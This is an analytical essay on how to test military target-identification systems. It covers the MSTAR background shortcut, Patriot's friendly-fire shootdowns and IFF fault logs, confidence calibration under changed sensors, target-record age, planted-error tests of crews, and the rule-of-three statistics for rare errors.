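Programs can score well on some tests without recognising the target. In the 1990s US military researchers collected MSTAR, a set of radar images of tanks and other vehicles that became the standard benchmark for programs that recognise vehicles by radar. The images of each type of vehicle came mostly from one patch of ground, which appeared in both the training and test images. Researchers later found that a program could often name the vehicle from the background alone. A program with a high score might therefore have learned the terrain, which would not help it once the tank moved to different ground. Testers can easily check for this by erasing the vehicles from the images and seeing whether the score stays high.

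An interception rate from a missile range has a similar flaw. Range staff clear other aircraft out of the area for safety before a live shot, so everything left in the sky is a target. A battery programmed to fire at every track would score as well as one that could tell a missile from an airliner. The test does measure whether the interceptor hits what the crew aims at, which matters in war. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 "a substantial success", even though Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft.

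Admiral Fogarty's proposed exercise, with drones imitating airliners, would have tested identification as well.

### What Patriot's tests had already found

Army tests before 2003 had revealed Patriot's misclassifications. Hawley later reviewed test reports and human-factors assessments going back to the mid-1980s to find out why the warnings had led to so little action. He concluded that many of the difficulties had begun to appear in the earlier results, and that several groups had each found a reason not to act on them.

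- Developers looked for technical cures, such as more artificial intelligence and better ways of recognising an aircraft from its radar echo. Classification remained unreliable.
- Evaluators often dismissed problems with operators as isolated training issues that somebody could fix later. In most cases nobody did.
- The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's known mistakes, and never tested whether they could.
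- Patriot's apparent success against Scud missiles in 1991 made the problem seem less urgent to the people who used the system.

The tests also measured the wrong things. Specialists in human factors, Hawley's field, concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires, even after the operator's job had changed from running the system to supervising it. Army testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of the system's performance. A crew could therefore shoot down a friendly aircraft in a test and the hardware could still pass.

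False engagements in mixed-traffic tests probably predict errors in the field better than any other measure. Patriot misclassified tracks in tests before the war, three airmen died because of misclassification during it, and friendly aircraft were shot down again in the 2006 test of the new software. According to Hawley, the Army's request to release that software still mostly left out the human problems. The Army Evaluation Center had concluded that operators needed more preparation to use the software than the Army's training standard provided.

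The evidence has weaknesses. Hawley gives no error rates from the tests, so nobody can compare them with the wartime rate of one shootdown in 20,500 sorties. Test reports on any weapon contain warnings about problems that never killed anyone, and a researcher who already knows how the accident happened will notice the warnings that match it. The soldiers in the 2006 test had not met their training objectives, so a better-prepared crew might have made fewer mistakes. But crews in 2003 were poorly prepared too, which makes the test more realistic in that respect.

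### Faults that turn up every day

Shootdowns of friendly aircraft are rare, but the faults that contribute to them are common enough to count. If friendly aircraft fail to answer 200 of a battery's 10,000 IFF queries, the failure rate is 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. If the Army logged these failures, it would know within weeks which batteries had a problem.

There is direct evidence that the problem would have shown up in such logs. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly in the 2003 war, and that this was "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had shown the same thing. The board was puzzled that the problem had never drawn enough support for a robust fix. Two decades later, the Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks before the ship fired on two friendly jets.

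IFF fault rates are less closely tied to individual shootdowns. Exercise records on Mode 4 might not have predicted the Tornado's probable power failure. Other ships reportedly had the same IFF problem as the Gettysburg but are not known to have shot down friendly aircraft. A high fault rate is therefore a reason for a commander to require other evidence before firing, but it is a poor predictor of which ship will make the next mistake.

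Testers should record in the same log how often data links fail in normal use, then cut the links at least that often during exercises. In 2003 a battery could be "very much alone", in the Board's words, with only a weak connection to its own battalion. A test that kept every link working would have overstated how much the crew could learn from its neighbours.

### Confidence that does not travel

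Many recognition programs attach a confidence score to each label. The scores are calibrated if labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Commanders can use calibrated scores to set a firing threshold, but the scores can become miscalibrated when conditions change.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that recognised missiles. It was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, only about 25% of its labels were right, but its confidence stayed at about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. A commander who required 90% confidence would have expected about one label in ten to be wrong, when about three in four were.

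Extra looks make this fault worse. In Wald's test, if the odds that a target is hostile start even, a label with 90% confidence multiplies them by nine. Four such labels would multiply them by more than 6,000, past the firing ratio of 990 in the earlier example. But if the labels are right only a quarter of the time, each one should lower the odds. Larwood and colleagues warn of a related fault, in which a program gives the same piece of evidence more weight each time it arrives.

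Testing calibration takes far fewer trials than measuring the rate of shootdowns. On 20 labelled images from the new sensor, a calibrated program would get about 18 right, while Simpson's program would have got about five. But testers need to know which new conditions to try, and an enemy will look for others by painting vehicles, building decoys or jamming the radar.

No public investigation has traced a false engagement to badly calibrated confidence scores. The nearest case is the Tornado, which the computer mislabelled using criteria that were too broad.

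### The date on a target record

For fixed targets, the age of the information serves the same purpose as a fault log. Judging by satellite images, the record of the Minab school was at least nine years out of date when the missiles hit. If 2% of the buildings on a list change use each year, about 18% will have changed after ten years. The real figure for military sites may be lower, but a commander who knows the age of each record can see which ones to check first.

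The date must be that of the last independent confirmation, such as an analyst's comparison of a new image with the old one. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting the database, so the date of the last review would have been falsely reassuring. Even a recent confirmation doesn't show who is inside, since a family may have taken shelter in a barracks after an analyst confirmed it.

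### Planting mistakes

Testers can measure human supervision by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the crew rejects. Airport security services do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags to see whether the screener notices. Twenty planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish a crew that catches 80% of them from one that catches 30%. The tester must also count the correct recommendations that the crew rejects, because a crew that rejected everything would catch every planted error but fail to stop any missiles.

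The laboratory experiments and the Patriot crews' misplaced trust in 2003 suggest that crews who reject few planted errors would also miss real ones, but no published study appears to have followed such crews into combat. Crews who know about the planted errors may also be more careful than usual, which would make the measurement slightly less accurate but might save lives.

Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which commanders can do from ordinary records without planting errors. If software gets one recommendation in ten wrong, the chance that 50 in a row are correct is about half of one per cent, so an officer who has approved 50 in a row has almost certainly approved a mistake.

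### How many clean encounters are enough?

Suppose a weapon has a chance p of firing on any harmless aircraft it meets. The chance that it fires on none in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If a test of n encounters produces no such errors, testers by convention rule out values of p that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, they can rule out any p above 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

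A hundred encounters without an error show only that a weapon's error rate is probably below 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the weapon needs 300,000 encounters without an error, or about 474,000 if it makes one mistake. At 100 friendly flights a day, 300,000 encounters would take more than eight years, and the count would have to start again after a significant software change.

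The rule explains why a sensible test programme can miss a dangerous weapon. At Patriot's wartime rate of one shootdown in 20,500 sorties, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95% chance of producing no shootdowns. Friendly kills were common in the 2006 test, presumably because it presented difficult situations far more often than the war had. Such a test can reveal weaknesses, but its error rate does not predict the error rate in the field.

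Comparing people with machines takes even more encounters. Suppose crews fire on one friendly aircraft in 20,000 and a computer fires on one in 40,000. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 900,000 encounters each for the crews and the computer, and about 68 friendly aircraft would be shot down. Nobody could run that trial with live missiles, so any claim that a machine makes half as many of these errors has to rest on indirect evidence.

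One substitute is to connect the weapon's computer to a live radar with the launchers locked and record what it would have fired on. A radar that tracked 3,000 airliners a day would collect 300,000 encounters in 100 days, including real cases of broken transponders and delayed flights. But the encounters would not be fully independent, because airliners repeat the same routes. The test would also not include jamming or missile attacks on the crew.

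Another substitute is to estimate each step separately. If 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF, the computer labels one silent aircraft in 100 as a missile, and the crew approves half of those labels, the overall risk to a friendly aircraft is one in 10,000. A tester can measure each rate with a few hundred or a few thousand trials. Multiplying them is valid only if each rate stays the same in the conditions that cause the other failures. On a bad night, faulty equipment might lose half the replies, the computer might mislabel 5% of the silent aircraft, and a frightened crew might approve 90% of its labels. The risk is then about one in 44. The bad-night figure is the relevant one because the nine cases compared earlier all arose under that kind of pressure.

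### What simulation can add

A computer can run 300,000 simulated encounters overnight, but its main advantage is that testers can choose the difficult ones. If one aircraft in 1,000 has a broken transponder, only about one in 1,000 random encounters would test that condition. If testers instead simulate 3,000 aircraft with broken transponders and the weapon fires on none of them, then by the rule of three, its error rate in that condition is below one in 1,000. Because only one aircraft in 1,000 has a broken transponder, the risk from that cause is below one in a million flights.

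Simulation can also test how close a weapon is to making a mistake. Testers could take recorded tracks of friendly aircraft, change their speed, height and rate of descent slightly, and count how many the computer then relabels as missiles. The Tornado's label depended on its descent. If small changes had caused the computer to label many recorded jets as anti-radiation missiles, the Army would have had reason to narrow the criteria before the war.

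These results depend on how accurately the simulator models the world. A simulator with one radar in an empty sky would never have produced the ghost tracks that Postol suspected. The simulator also needs a realistic rate of transponder failures, which is another reason to keep fault logs. A simple check is to run the simulator under the conditions of past accidents, including the missing codes and broken links, and see whether it reproduces the shootdowns. A simulator that failed this check would be a poor basis for any claim about safety, though passing would not prove that it could predict a new kind of accident.

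People are the hardest part to simulate. DASH-3 deliberately stressed its planners, but they were volunteers who knew that no missile was coming. A simulation without a crew can still show how often the computer presents a wrong label. Measuring how often a crew would accept that label requires real operators, preferably at the end of a long, quiet watch.

In the last column of the table, "recorded" means testers or investigators documented a link with actual errors, and "inferred" means the link is based on reasoning or on experiments with other people.

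| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out | Evidence linking it to field errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Whether a crew can fire before impact | Whether the target is hostile | Recorded for missed engagements (the Stark). For false ones it can point the wrong way: waiting would probably have saved the Tornado |
| Kill-chain time | Delay between finding and attacking | Whether the time saved came from moving data or from checking | Inferred: haste reportedly contributed to the Minab strike |
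| Targets per hour | Output of a targeting staff | Errors, and minutes of checking per target | Inferred: more targets leave less time for each |
| Viability of battle plans | Whether a plan would work | Whether the target is the right one | None found |
| Average recognition accuracy | Performance on one mix of images | Poor conditions, precision, and reliance on background | Recorded that accuracy fell in snow; link to wrongful strikes inferred |
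| Interception rate on a cleared range | Whether interceptors hit their targets | Every chance of hitting a friendly aircraft | None for false engagements |
| False engagements in exercises with mixed traffic | Errors by computer and crew together | Real fear, and a realistic error rate | Recorded for Patriot before, during and after the 2003 war |
| IFF and data-link fault logs | How often identifying information goes missing | How the crew responds to the gap | Recorded before the 2003 war and the Gettysburg shootdown; use in ranking units by risk inferred |
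| Age of target records | How long since anyone confirmed a site's use | People who have arrived since | Recorded at Minab, though from unnamed officials; general link inferred |
| Calibration under changed conditions | Whether confidence scores remain reliable | Conditions nobody thought to test | Recorded in the 2021 Air Force test; link to field errors inferred |
| Rejection of planted errors | Whether supervisors catch mistakes | Carelessness when no one is testing | Inferred from laboratory experiments and from the Patriot crews' trust in their computer |
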